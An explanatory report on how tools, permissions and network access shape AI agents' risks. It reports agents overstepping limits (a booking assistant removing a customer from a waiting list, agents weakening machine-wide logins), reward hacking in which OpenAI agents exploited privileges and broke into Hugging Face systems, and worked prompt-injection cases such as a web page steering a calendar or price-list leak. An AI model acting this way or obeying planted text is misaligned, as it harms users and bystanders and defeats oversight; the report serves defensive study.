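# How tools, network access and learning from other models change the risks of an AI model

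## What a model's risk profile is, and how access changes it

The risk profile of an AI system is the set of harms it could cause, each with a likelihood and a severity. It depends on the system's AI model and on the tools that model can operate, the networks it can reach and the other AI systems it can learn from. A developer can therefore change the risk profile a good deal without changing the model. For example, a language model that makes a mistake in a chat window can mislead the person who reads the answer. If a company connects the same model to its payment system, the same mistake can send money to the wrong account.

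In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries report that AI systems able to act on their own increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They warn that the privileges an organisation grants such a system "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, and advise organisations to use these systems only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

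The habit of treating risk as a list comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined it as a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario *s*, its likelihood *p* and its consequence *x*:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}

Engineers can reduce such a list to one number by multiplying each scenario's probability by its damage, as in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, and then adding up the results. Unlike a profile, this total doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. A fault that costs €10 a thousand times a year and a disaster that costs €1 million once a century both average €10,000 a year, but few people would prepare for them in the same way.

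The EU's AI Act also defines risk through the probability and severity of harm. In its risk framework, the US standards institute NIST asks organisations to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact they identify. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts this framework for large AI models.

### The basic terms

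A *model*, in the narrow sense, is a trained network, consisting of its architecture and its weights, the numbers set during training. A language model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file or send a message by itself. The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its instructions and tools and carries out its requests. A *tool call* is a request the model writes in a fixed format, for example to run a program or send an email. The harness returns the result as more text. When the harness repeats this cycle, so that the model chooses an action, sees the result and continues until a task is done, the model is working as an *agent*. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a *transcript* is the full record of a run. Developers often confine runs to a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent away from all other systems.

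An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity for acting on the world that a system's surroundings give it, such as an internet connection or a mail account. The term comes from ecological psychology. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) give the example of a football, which offers a game only to someone who finds it, knows how to play and lives among people who want to play. A *permission* is what the people in charge authorise a system to do with its affordances, whether or not it could do more. A *propensity* is how likely a model is, in a given situation, to attempt an action it can take.

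Usage of the terms "affordance" and "capability" varies. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for agents, uses "affordance" for the components and design of a system and "capability" for kinds of action, such as executing code. The framework sorts agents by capability because a single tool can allow several actions. For example, one connector to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit its own code.

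### Three kinds of capability

To say that a system "can" do something is ambiguous, and much confusion about AI risk starts there. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024), written at the London evaluation organisation Apollo Research, separate three meanings:

- *Absolute capabilities* are the behaviours a system could exhibit "given any hypothetical set of available affordances", whether or not it can get hold of them.
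- *Contextual capabilities* are the behaviours it could exhibit "right now", with the affordances it currently has.
- *Reachable capabilities* are the contextual ones plus everything the system could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from where it stands.

Contextual capabilities are a subset of reachable capabilities, which are a subset of absolute capabilities. A trained chatbot unloaded in cold storage has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the reachable or contextual capability. A system that has the skills to browse the web but no connection lacks the contextual capability to browse. The paper's example of reachable capability is a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can use a web browser to find a calculator and get the sum right.

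New affordances enlarge the other two sets of capabilities without changing absolute capabilities. Training on a fixed body of text may greatly increase absolute capabilities, but during training the system can only predict the next piece of text. The danger increases later, and rather suddenly, when somebody connects the finished model to outside tools or systems. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want auditors to review any decision that widens a system's affordances, including easily overlooked ones such as releasing the system to more users, loosening its guardrails or training it on live interactions with people.

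Reachable capabilities are hard to assess because the list of tools a system has been given doesn't show them. For example, a system that can only communicate with researchers through a single terminal has small contextual capabilities. But if it is persuasive enough to get the researchers to give it internet access, its reachable capabilities are already large.

Learning from another model involves further training, which alters the weights and with them both absolute capabilities and propensities, even if the model's tools stay the same. This training can require little compute: Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which extra training with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved a language model's performance.

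These definitions do not fully separate access from ability, because models also learn from text they read while working. Sharkey and colleagues therefore hold that changing a model's prompt or reference database may change its absolute capabilities. In their example, a model with no skill at attacking computer networks may acquire some once its instructions include the documentation for attack software. An agent with a browser can fetch such documentation itself, so testing a model without a browser gives little evidence of what it can do with one. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, commits developers to evaluate a model with tools and surrounding software that match its expected use.

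### Affordances and permissions as levers

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, turns the idea of affordances into advice about loss of control. This is broadly a situation in which people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities would lead to loss of control, what skills each one consists of, at what level it becomes dangerous or how several might combine. The playbook avoids these disputes by concentrating on three things that a deploying organisation decides for itself: deployment context, affordances and permissions.

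A model's deployment context combines its setting with its use. An army might use one model to transliterate archival documents and another in a targeting system. Both models share a setting, but only the second is a high-stakes deployment. A model's affordances determine how much of its ability it can use in a given context. Access to email lets it write to people, and access to cloud account management could let it assign itself more computing resources or raise its own privileges. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to ask whether the task needs a given affordance, to think through every action the affordance would enable, and to consider that a future system might persuade its users to grant it more affordances.

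Permissions further limit what an agent can do with the access it has. For example, an agent may be able to connect to a social media site and read posts there but lack permission to publish. Permission to publish has no effect if the agent can't connect to the site. The playbook recommends granting only the permissions the task requires, a rule known in computer security as least privilege.

The way an organisation sets an agent's permissions greatly affects how much protection they give. An agent cannot publish through a harness that blocks publishing, but if the only barrier is a sentence in its instructions, it still has the affordance, and protection depends entirely on its propensity to comply. The playbook's wording covers both cases, referring to actions a system "is authorized to take" and to what its developers have "enabled" it to do.

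Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may not last. Every restriction also makes a system less useful, so commercial and strategic pressure will push towards broader access. A much more capable system might also get around the restrictions.

### A product for sorting the evidence

For any single harm, the pieces introduced so far fit into a product:

risk = P(able) × P(attempts, if able) × P(nothing stops it, if it attempts) × severity

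The first term is the chance that the system can cause the harm with the access it has or could acquire. The second is the chance that it tries, which for accidental harms means that it takes the harmful action, with or without any aim. The third covers anything that might stop the harm, such as a sandbox, a human who must approve the action, or a monitor that raises an alarm in time. These three terms together make up the likelihood in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet.

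The product is a way to sort evidence rather than a measured formula, since nobody knows the values for most real deployments and severity is more a range than a number. The terms also depend on one another. A new tool can raise several at once, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The product is still useful as a check on careless inference. It keeps readers from treating a capability result as evidence that a model will attempt harm, or a record of good behaviour as evidence that little would have happened had the model misbehaved. If any term is close to zero, the harm is unlikely however large the others are, but only while that term stays close to zero.

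The EU code similarly lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as separate sources of risk. Affordances include access to tools and to other AI models, the level of human oversight and the number of users.

Of the three probabilities, the chance of an attempt is probably the hardest to establish. One demonstration is enough to prove that a system has a capability, but to establish a propensity, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, evaluators need a representative sample of the very large range of situations the system will meet. Tests can also miss rare behavior that becomes frequent at scale. For example, an agent that overstepped its instructions in one run out of 10,000 would have a 99% chance of completing 100 test runs without a lapse, yet in a service that handles 10,000 runs a day, it would overstep about once a day.

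### Four sources of harm

The product does not show why an agent would take a harmful action. There are four main reasons, and for each it helps to ask who, if anyone, wanted the harm.

In *misuse*, the person giving the instructions wants the harm to happen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The insider has no authority over the logs, but the agent deletes them because it has the access to do so.

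In an *honest error*, the model misreads an ambiguous request or gets a fact wrong, acts on the mistake, and causes harm that nobody wants. Stix and colleagues distinguish "pure malfunctions" from misalignment, which is a mismatch between a system's goals and those of the people it serves. They argue that malfunctions might still occur even if researchers solved misalignment.

In *redirection by outside content*, a third party places text in web pages, documents or messages that an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. This is called *prompt injection*. The agencies give the example of a phishing email whose hidden purpose is to make an email-monitoring agent download malware.

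The remaining source is the model's *own pursuit of its task beyond what its user or operator allowed*. The model understands the goal and no one asks it to cause harm, but it reaches the goal by a forbidden or unwanted route, as when an agent told to maximise a server's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to press reports of a small real case, in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo.

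Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" when a person with few privileges manipulates an agent with many. This is misuse if the person is the agent's user and redirection if not. The categories are still useful because each needs different remedies. Training a model to refuse criminal requests does little to prevent a misaddressed payment, and a filter for planted instructions would not have helped the customer on the waiting list.

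### One email assistant, four levels of access

In this example, an office worker uses a model to summarise email, and the harm is that a confidential message reaches an outsider. Only the model's access grows, while its weights stay the same. The entries below are illustrative judgements.

| Access | Able to leak | Attempts | Nothing stops it | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Almost nil | Low | Unlikely: the worker sees every output | One pasted message |
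| Read access to the mailbox | Almost nil | Higher | Still unlikely | The whole mailbox |
| Permission to send | High | Still elevated | Depends on approval and recipient limits | The whole mailbox, with no recall |
| Open internet connection | High | Higher again | More likely: many exits | The mailbox and other people's systems |

When the model has no tools, a worker pastes in a message and reads the summary. The model receives only that message, and its reply goes back to the worker. The likely harm is a mistake, such as a summary that omits a deadline.

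Read access lets the harness search the mailbox and pass messages to the model. Severity rises because the model can now reach years of correspondence. The chance of an attempt also rises, because the worker no longer chooses what the model reads, and anyone who knows the address can put text in front of it. The risk of a leak hardly changes, since the summary still goes only to the worker. But the risk of other harms on the list grows, including misuse. For example, someone who sits down at the worker's unlocked computer can now have the model search the whole archive for passwords.

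Permission to send email raises the term that had kept the product low. The model could already write a message forwarding a contract to a stranger, and now the harness will send it. The planted instruction that was harmless a step earlier can now do damage, and so can the other sources of harm. The model may confuse two people with the same surname and email the wrong one, or, when asked to get a meeting moved, promise a client something the worker never offered. How much of this gets through depends on the third term, where the organisation still has good options. The worker can approve each draft, and the mail server can reject any address outside the company.

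An open internet connection adds little to the model's already high ability to leak a message, but it weakens the barriers. *Outbound traffic*, the data sent from the agent's environment to systems outside it, no longer has to pass through the mail server, so a rule about recipients covers only one of many ways to send data out. Strangers can now plant instructions in web pages as well as in incoming mail. The risk profile also includes new harms, because the agent's reachable capabilities now include whatever it can do with the services, accounts and software it finds online. Some of these harms fall on people who have no connection with the worker or the company, just as the gym assistant harmed the customer who lost a place in the queue.

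## How tools turn a model's mistakes into actions

The harm from a mistake by an agent such as the email assistant depends on the exchange between the model and its harness, the tool involved, and how many more steps follow.

### The tool-call loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, breaks the exchange into steps that repeat until the task is done:

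1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool, including the inputs it accepts. The model never sees the code behind a tool.
2. The model replies with a structured request, such as the name of an email tool with a recipient, a subject and an attachment filled in. Nothing outside the conversation has changed yet.
3. The harness runs the code that belongs to the tool, usually on the customer's own systems.
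4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which either requests another tool or finishes.

An error can occur at any of these steps. A vague description may lead the model to pick the wrong tool, and a faulty tool may return a wrong result. Suppose the worker asks the assistant to send a draft contract to Ms Chen, but the address book lists two people with that name and the model picks the wrong one. The harness finds a valid address, the mail server accepts the message, and the result comes back as "sent".

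The mistake then becomes part of the history the model works from. The model may record in the client file that Ms Chen has the contract, and when the other Ms Chen writes back with a question, it may answer her. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this spread of a small error into consequential actions "action amplification".

The result a tool returns can also help a model correct a mistake. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, describes an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent identifies that it doesn't have the figure for the cap and asks whether it should look up the company's policy. It can do this because the expense system flagged the problem. The misdirected contract broke no rule that any software was checking, so nothing prompted the model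 to review what it had done.

### Sorting tools by what they do to risk

The most basic distinction is between tools that read and tools that write. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 public agent tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which change something outside the model. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show whether an agent ever called the tool.

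Most changes that agents make can probably be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls. A Claude model classified each call separately, so the figure would miss a series of small reversible edits that add up to lasting damage.

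*SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rates each tool on the type of operation it performs, how sensitive its inputs are, and how far the effects of a failure would reach. It rates irreversible operations as riskier. The table applies these distinctions to some common tools, with illustrative entries.

| Tool | Reads or writes | Can the user undo it? | Sensitivity of inputs | Who bears an error |
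|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather lookup | Reads | Nothing to undo | Low | The user |
| File editor with saved versions | Writes | Yes | Varies | People who rely on the file |
| Bank transfer | Writes | Rarely | High | The account holder |
| Company-wide login settings | Writes | Yes, but not what happened in the meantime | High | Everyone at the company |

A tool's own properties are only part of the risk. One of the benchmark's instructions asks an agent to download the user's medical report and send it to a group of colleagues. Downloading a file and sending a message are both routine, and the danger lies in what this particular message contains. Xia and colleagues therefore score a whole plan before the agent carries it out:

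S = U + max(T + C)

U is the risk of the user's instruction, T is the risk of a tool, and C is the risk of a specific call with its inputs filled in. The formula uses the highest value of T + C among the calls in the plan, on the reasoning that one dangerous call makes the whole plan dangerous. If S exceeds 10, the agent should get confirmation before proceeding.

The researchers tested this on 1,200 risky instructions. With the scoring method, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, recognised 83.0% of those that involved several applications, compared with 71.5% when simply asked whether the instruction was risky. Without the tool ratings, the figure dropped to 72.4%, so the ratings helped the model recognise risky instructions. But every instruction was risky, so a method that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The results don't show how often the method would delay harmless work.

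Taking the maximum also misses the risk of combining calls. Two calls of moderate risk together score no higher than the riskier one alone, even if one fetches a secret and the other publishes it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains the leading open standard for connecting tools to models, stresses that whether an email search tool is dangerous depends on what other tools the agent has. The standard lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with the outside world. Software that follows the standard assumes the worst about unlabeled tools. The project treats the labels as hints, since a supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

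### Authority beyond what the task needs

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, offers a compact way to describe the whole arrangement. An agent is a tuple

A = (M, T, E, P)

where M is the model, T the set of tools, E the environment in which they run and P the authority available to the agent. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and the surplus flows through the tools, particularly if outside content is steering the agent.

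P includes both the permissions that somebody deliberately granted and *ambient authority*, which is whatever the environment passes on to any program that runs there, such as passwords stored in its settings or a connection to internal services. A company may give a coding agent a command line so that it can run tests. If the same machine holds the keys to the company's cloud storage, every command the agent runs can use them, even though nobody decided to give the agent that access.

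Goel tested the idea on an agent built on GPT-5.1, running four scenarios ten times each, first without and then with a simple safeguard. In one scenario, the task needed only tools for reading and writing files, but the agent used the command line in four runs. Removing the command line stopped it from doing so, though completed tasks fell from seven to six. In another scenario, the agent exposed secrets from its environment in all ten runs, and in none after Goel removed the secrets. A filter against planted instructions was less effective, reducing unsafe runs from nine to five.

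With only ten runs, four out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, and Goel presents the experiment as an illustration and doesn't claim to show how common the problem is. The contrast between the safeguards is more informative than the rates. Removing permissions the task doesn't need works whatever the model does, while the filter has to distinguish a planted instruction from legitimate material.

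An agent can cause harm even when it has only the permissions its task requires. If the task involves emailing a contract, for example, the agent needs permission to send email and can send the contract to the wrong Ms Chen. Restricting permissions to this minimum limits how far a mistake can reach, but the agent can still make mistakes within the task, and it will make more of them on longer tasks.

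### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose an agent takes *n* steps at which an error could do harm, and that at each of them the chance of a harmful error is *p*. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harmful error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 50 steps independently has a 2% chance of a harmful error, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With a 0.1% chance per step, it is about 5%. If people respond to that improvement by assigning longer tasks, the risk rises again, reaching about 39% for a task with 500 steps. The same formula applies to ordinary errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time. Its chance of finishing a task without any errors drops below one half at 69 steps.

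Errors are independent if an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next. Real agents' errors are far from independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), researchers labelled each step of agents' runs as correct or incorrect. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

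Part of the gap may come from the tasks, since a hard task produces many errors whether or not one leads to another. But earlier errors also directly affect later steps, because the model reads its own history before each one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which planting wrong answers in that history lowered later accuracy. Based on a manual review of failed runs, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimated that between 20% and 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled this pattern.

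When errors cluster, more runs are free of errors, but the runs that go wrong contain more of them. The software engineering rates imply that, over a long run, about 4.8% of steps are wrong. If those errors were independent, 91% of 50-step runs would contain at least one. With the errors clustered as measured, the share is about 79%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors a useful null model but concludes that actual runs tend either to go fine or to go badly off course.

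Tests of the formula against agents' success rates have given mixed results. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Based on one model's success rate on short tasks, the formula gives a rate of 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but the model's actual rate was 22.2%. The average across all ten models fell less than the formula implies, from 76.3% on the short tasks to 50.5% on the longer ones, instead of to roughly 34%.

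Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person, which would give every agent a half-life, like a radioactive substance. In 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis, concluding that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) disputes that data on success rates can show whether it does. If some tasks are much harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the tasks still in progress are mostly easy, so the average risk appears to fall even if it is constant within each task.

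For safety, what happens after the first error matters as much as the chance of making one. An agent that notices a bad edit can reverse it, and in the model from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, survival over a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects and repairs its errors. Current agents seem poor at this. In 84.1% of the failed runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, the last step looked correct on its own, so a person who checked only that step would have seen nothing wrong. Even an agent that detects its error can't take back an email or a payment, so the most useful steps to reduce are the irreversible ones.

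### Harm from ordinary instructions

The arithmetic requires a value for *p*, but harmful actions in response to ordinary requests are too rare to measure easily. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such actions in computer-use agents, which operate a desktop with a mouse and keyboard. They counted an action only if it was unsafe, departed from what the user wanted, arose without an attacker or a harmful request, and was part of a deliberate course of action. They did not count slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save".

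The AutoElicit system starts from tasks in OSWorld, a standard benchmark of desktop work, and works in two stages. In the first, a language model studies a task, proposes a harm that could plausibly occur and rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models check that the new wording still reads like a realistic, innocent request. This stage produced 361 starting points from 66 tasks. In the second stage, an agent carries out the reworded instruction while other models review its actions. If no harm results, AutoElicit adjusts the wording and tries again, up to ten times.

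In one case, an agent was told to set up an account with restricted access to a computer. After a small change to the wording of its instructions, the agent altered the login settings for the whole machine, which weakened the security of every account on it.

AutoElicit drew harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for 72.5% of the starting points in tasks on the operating system and 60.8% in tasks across several applications. For OpenAI's Operator, the figures were 81.6% and 67.8%. The researchers had kept only tasks on which the agent did no harm in five runs with the original wording, so the harm came from AutoElicit's rewording. For the larger Claude 4.5 Opus, the figures were 85.0% and 86.7%, but its sample of 120 starting points was not filtered in this way. For Haiku, about one starting point in ten led to harm that the automatic evaluator rated high or critical.

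These percentages measure how often a determined search succeeds. They don't estimate *p*, because an ordinary user doesn't reword a request ten times until one version goes wrong. They also rely largely on automatic judgement. Three researchers reviewed a selection of the flagged cases and confirmed 79.5% of them. The transfer test is somewhat closer to normal use. Jones and colleagues gave 117 confirmed instructions, unchanged, to seven other agents and ran each instruction three times. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the instructions led to harm at least once. Those instructions had already caused harm with another agent, but the result shows that the problem isn't limited to one model.

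Many of the successful wordings left a limit unstated, as when a vague request to clean up led an agent to delete far too much. People often leave such limits unstated because a colleague would know them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) examines the same weakness in agents that write software, using harmless tasks that an agent can finish without exceeding its authority. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review that summarises the results, the tests comprised 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Anthropic's Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the instructions spelled out what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when they did not. *SNARE* (2026), which also built its scenarios to provoke overstepping and adapted them to each agent, found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agent products and five models.

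### Tools that nobody meant to grant

An agent can also overstep by using tools that don't appear on its list. A command line counts as one tool, but it can start any program on the machine. Some tools start processes that have more authority than the agent. Goel gives the example of the automated pipeline that many companies use to test and release software. An agent confined to a sandbox may be allowed to start the pipeline, which then runs with the credentials needed to change the live product. Configuration errors make still more unlisted tools available. The tools an agent can actually use therefore depend on every detail of its environment, and the agent may explore those details more thoroughly than the people who set it up.

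Training can teach a model to explore in this way. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents, during a test of their hacking skills, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs of the models involved, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). It found that the models had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings, particularly when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken.

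In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a social media site that ran inside its own test environment. The post had to show a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser was running with far higher privileges than the task needed, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. The automatic grading rewarded the agent because the post showed the right time.

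The model was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The grader checked only the result, so training also reinforced the method the model used to reach it. This is a case of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend. OpenAI found that the rate of such probing rose during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the intrusion. This evidence comes from OpenAI's own retrospective review of part of a single run, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is elsewhere. The mechanism is general, though. An agent that is rewarded for "solving" an unsolvable task learns to look for other tools. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says that at the scale of its training it is difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

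The habit carried over into testing. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised in a service meant for downloading software. Agents were more likely to join the discussion when they could work on a task for longer. So the chance of a harmful step can rise when a task is impossible and the agent keeps trying, rather than staying constant as in the simple arithmetic.

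The harness strongly affects this tendency. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task. With the harness and instructions of Codex, the company's coding product, the rate could drop to less than 1% of the rate under the sparse instructions used for testing research models.

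## How content an agent reads can redirect it

In OpenAI's hacking test, nobody told the agents to break into other systems. In prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider tries to direct the agent by placing instructions in text it will read.

### One stream of text

Most software keeps commands apart from data. A shop's website, for example, can send its database a fixed command and pass the customer's surname separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command. Programmers adopted this method to stop SQL injection, an attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection because both attacks exploit a mixture of trusted and untrusted text.

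A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result into one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and the model generates its output from the whole sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give a user's words more authority than a web page's. But the model learns this ranking as a tendency, and nothing in its architecture enforces it. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore see prompt injection as evidence that the system cannot maintain a stable order of who may give it instructions, and not only as a security bug.

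A rule against following any instructions found in content would not work, because people often want agents to follow such instructions. A worker who asks an agent to install a program expects it to follow the installation guide on the program's website. A worker who asks it to deal with the requests in an inbox gives some authority to everyone who sent a request. The agent has to judge which instructions the worker would endorse, and an attacker can write text that misleads it.

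Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to persuade a model to break its rules. A successful jailbreak may embarrass the model's developer, whereas the victim of a prompt injection is usually the user, who has done nothing unusual.

### From a web page to a tool call

Suppose the office worker's assistant can read web pages and edit the calendar, and the worker asks it to summarise a soup recipe. At the foot of the page, the site's owner has added a line asking AI assistants to put a reminder about a soup festival in the reader's calendar.

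The model requests the page, and the harness adds the page's text to the conversation, including the line about the festival. If the model treats that line as part of the page, it writes the summary and stops. If it treats the line as an instruction, it writes a calendar request with the date and title filled in. The harness checks that the request is valid and creates the reminder. The model then writes its summary, which may not mention the reminder.

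The harness has worked as its developers intended, and nobody has broken into the worker's computer. The harness has no way to distinguish this request from one the worker wanted, because both come from the model in the same format. A festival reminder does no harm, but the same steps can end in a call to any tool the assistant has. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, give the example of planted text that leads an agent to transfer a user's money. They argue that organisations should assess the whole system, since a weakness in one component can cause harm in another.

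An attacker doesn't need to know who the victim is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's pre-release tests, notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal a user's data if an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Each is useful, and few people would find any one of them alarming alone.

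Suppose the worker is preparing to negotiate with a supplier. The assistant can search the worker's mailbox, which contains a confidential price list, read the supplier's website, and send email. Somebody has planted a request on the website to send the price list to an outside address. With all three elements in place, a single misjudgement by the model is enough for the price list to be stolen. The table shows the effect of removing each element in turn.

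| Element removed | Why the planted request fails | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private data: the assistant has a new, empty mailbox | It has no price list to send | It emails strangers in the worker's name |
| Untrusted content: the assistant reads only files the worker wrote | No outsider can address it | It sends the price list to the wrong Ms Chen |
| A way out: the assistant can't send email or contact outside sites | The price list stays inside the company | It deletes messages or misreports the supplier's terms |

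Removing private data usually defeats the purpose of an assistant. Removing untrusted content is hard because it can come from the same tool as the private data, as when a mailbox contains messages from strangers. In 2025, researchers showed that a single tool can provide all three elements, using a GitHub connector that could read public comments, open private projects and publish changes. Users also create this combination themselves when they connect tools from different suppliers, none of whom has reviewed the combination.

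In later posts, Willison concludes that the way out is generally the easiest element to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the outbound requests ChatGPT can make. But ways out are easy to overlook. An agent may be able to pass on data by loading an image from another site or offering the user a link to click. In May 2026, Willison reported that files could leak from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork through emails that the agent could send to the user's own inbox without approval.

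Many harms don't need all three elements. Planted text can lead an agent to wipe a database even if the agent holds no secrets and cannot send data out. An agent with a payment tool can lose money without reading anything private. Untrusted content alone can also produce a misleading answer, which does harm if the user believes it. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still affect ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode. An organisation that has removed one of the three elements has dealt with one kind of theft, but it still needs to consider what planted text could make the agent do with each remaining tool.

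### How often injections succeed

How often prompt injection succeeds depends on the model, the type of agent, the safeguards around it and the number of attempts the attacker gets. Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. In June 2026, VentureBeat observed that the company broke its results down by type of agent and that other developers did not.

The broadest comparison between developers uses a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with several model developers and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions that worked well across models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, uses tools or operates a computer through its screen. According to Anthropic, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one attempt, 0.7% in ten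 and 1.0% in 15. The chance of success within 15 attempts was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

Gray Swan did not test all the models under identical conditions. It tested the Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, but with general filters that sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model. This made little difference, because attacks succeeded about as rarely against the older model. Other companies' models may have had extra safeguards.

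The results also depend on how recent the attacks are. In July, Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, the test included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the model's rate was 4.8%.

Testing a model against a fixed collection of attacks can make it look safer than it is, because a real attacker can adapt to the target. Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 therefore also reports tests in which the attacker refined its attacks. The table shows the results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

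| Type of agent | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Scenarios broken | Success with safeguards | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts | 13 of 40 | 0.18% of attempts | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% of attempts | 1 of 14 | 0.25% of attempts | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts | 11 of 129 | 0% of attempts | 0 of 129 |

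In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, Anthropic used its *auto mode*, which adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

### Why a low rate per attempt can mislead

In the coding test, fewer than one attempt in 170 worked, yet the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, about a third. If the attempts were independent, the formula for errors in long tasks would give a 67% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. The measured share was lower because the successes clustered in the weaker scenarios. The clustering was clearer in the computer-use test, where about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the average of 0.54%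 doesn't describe the rate in any of them.

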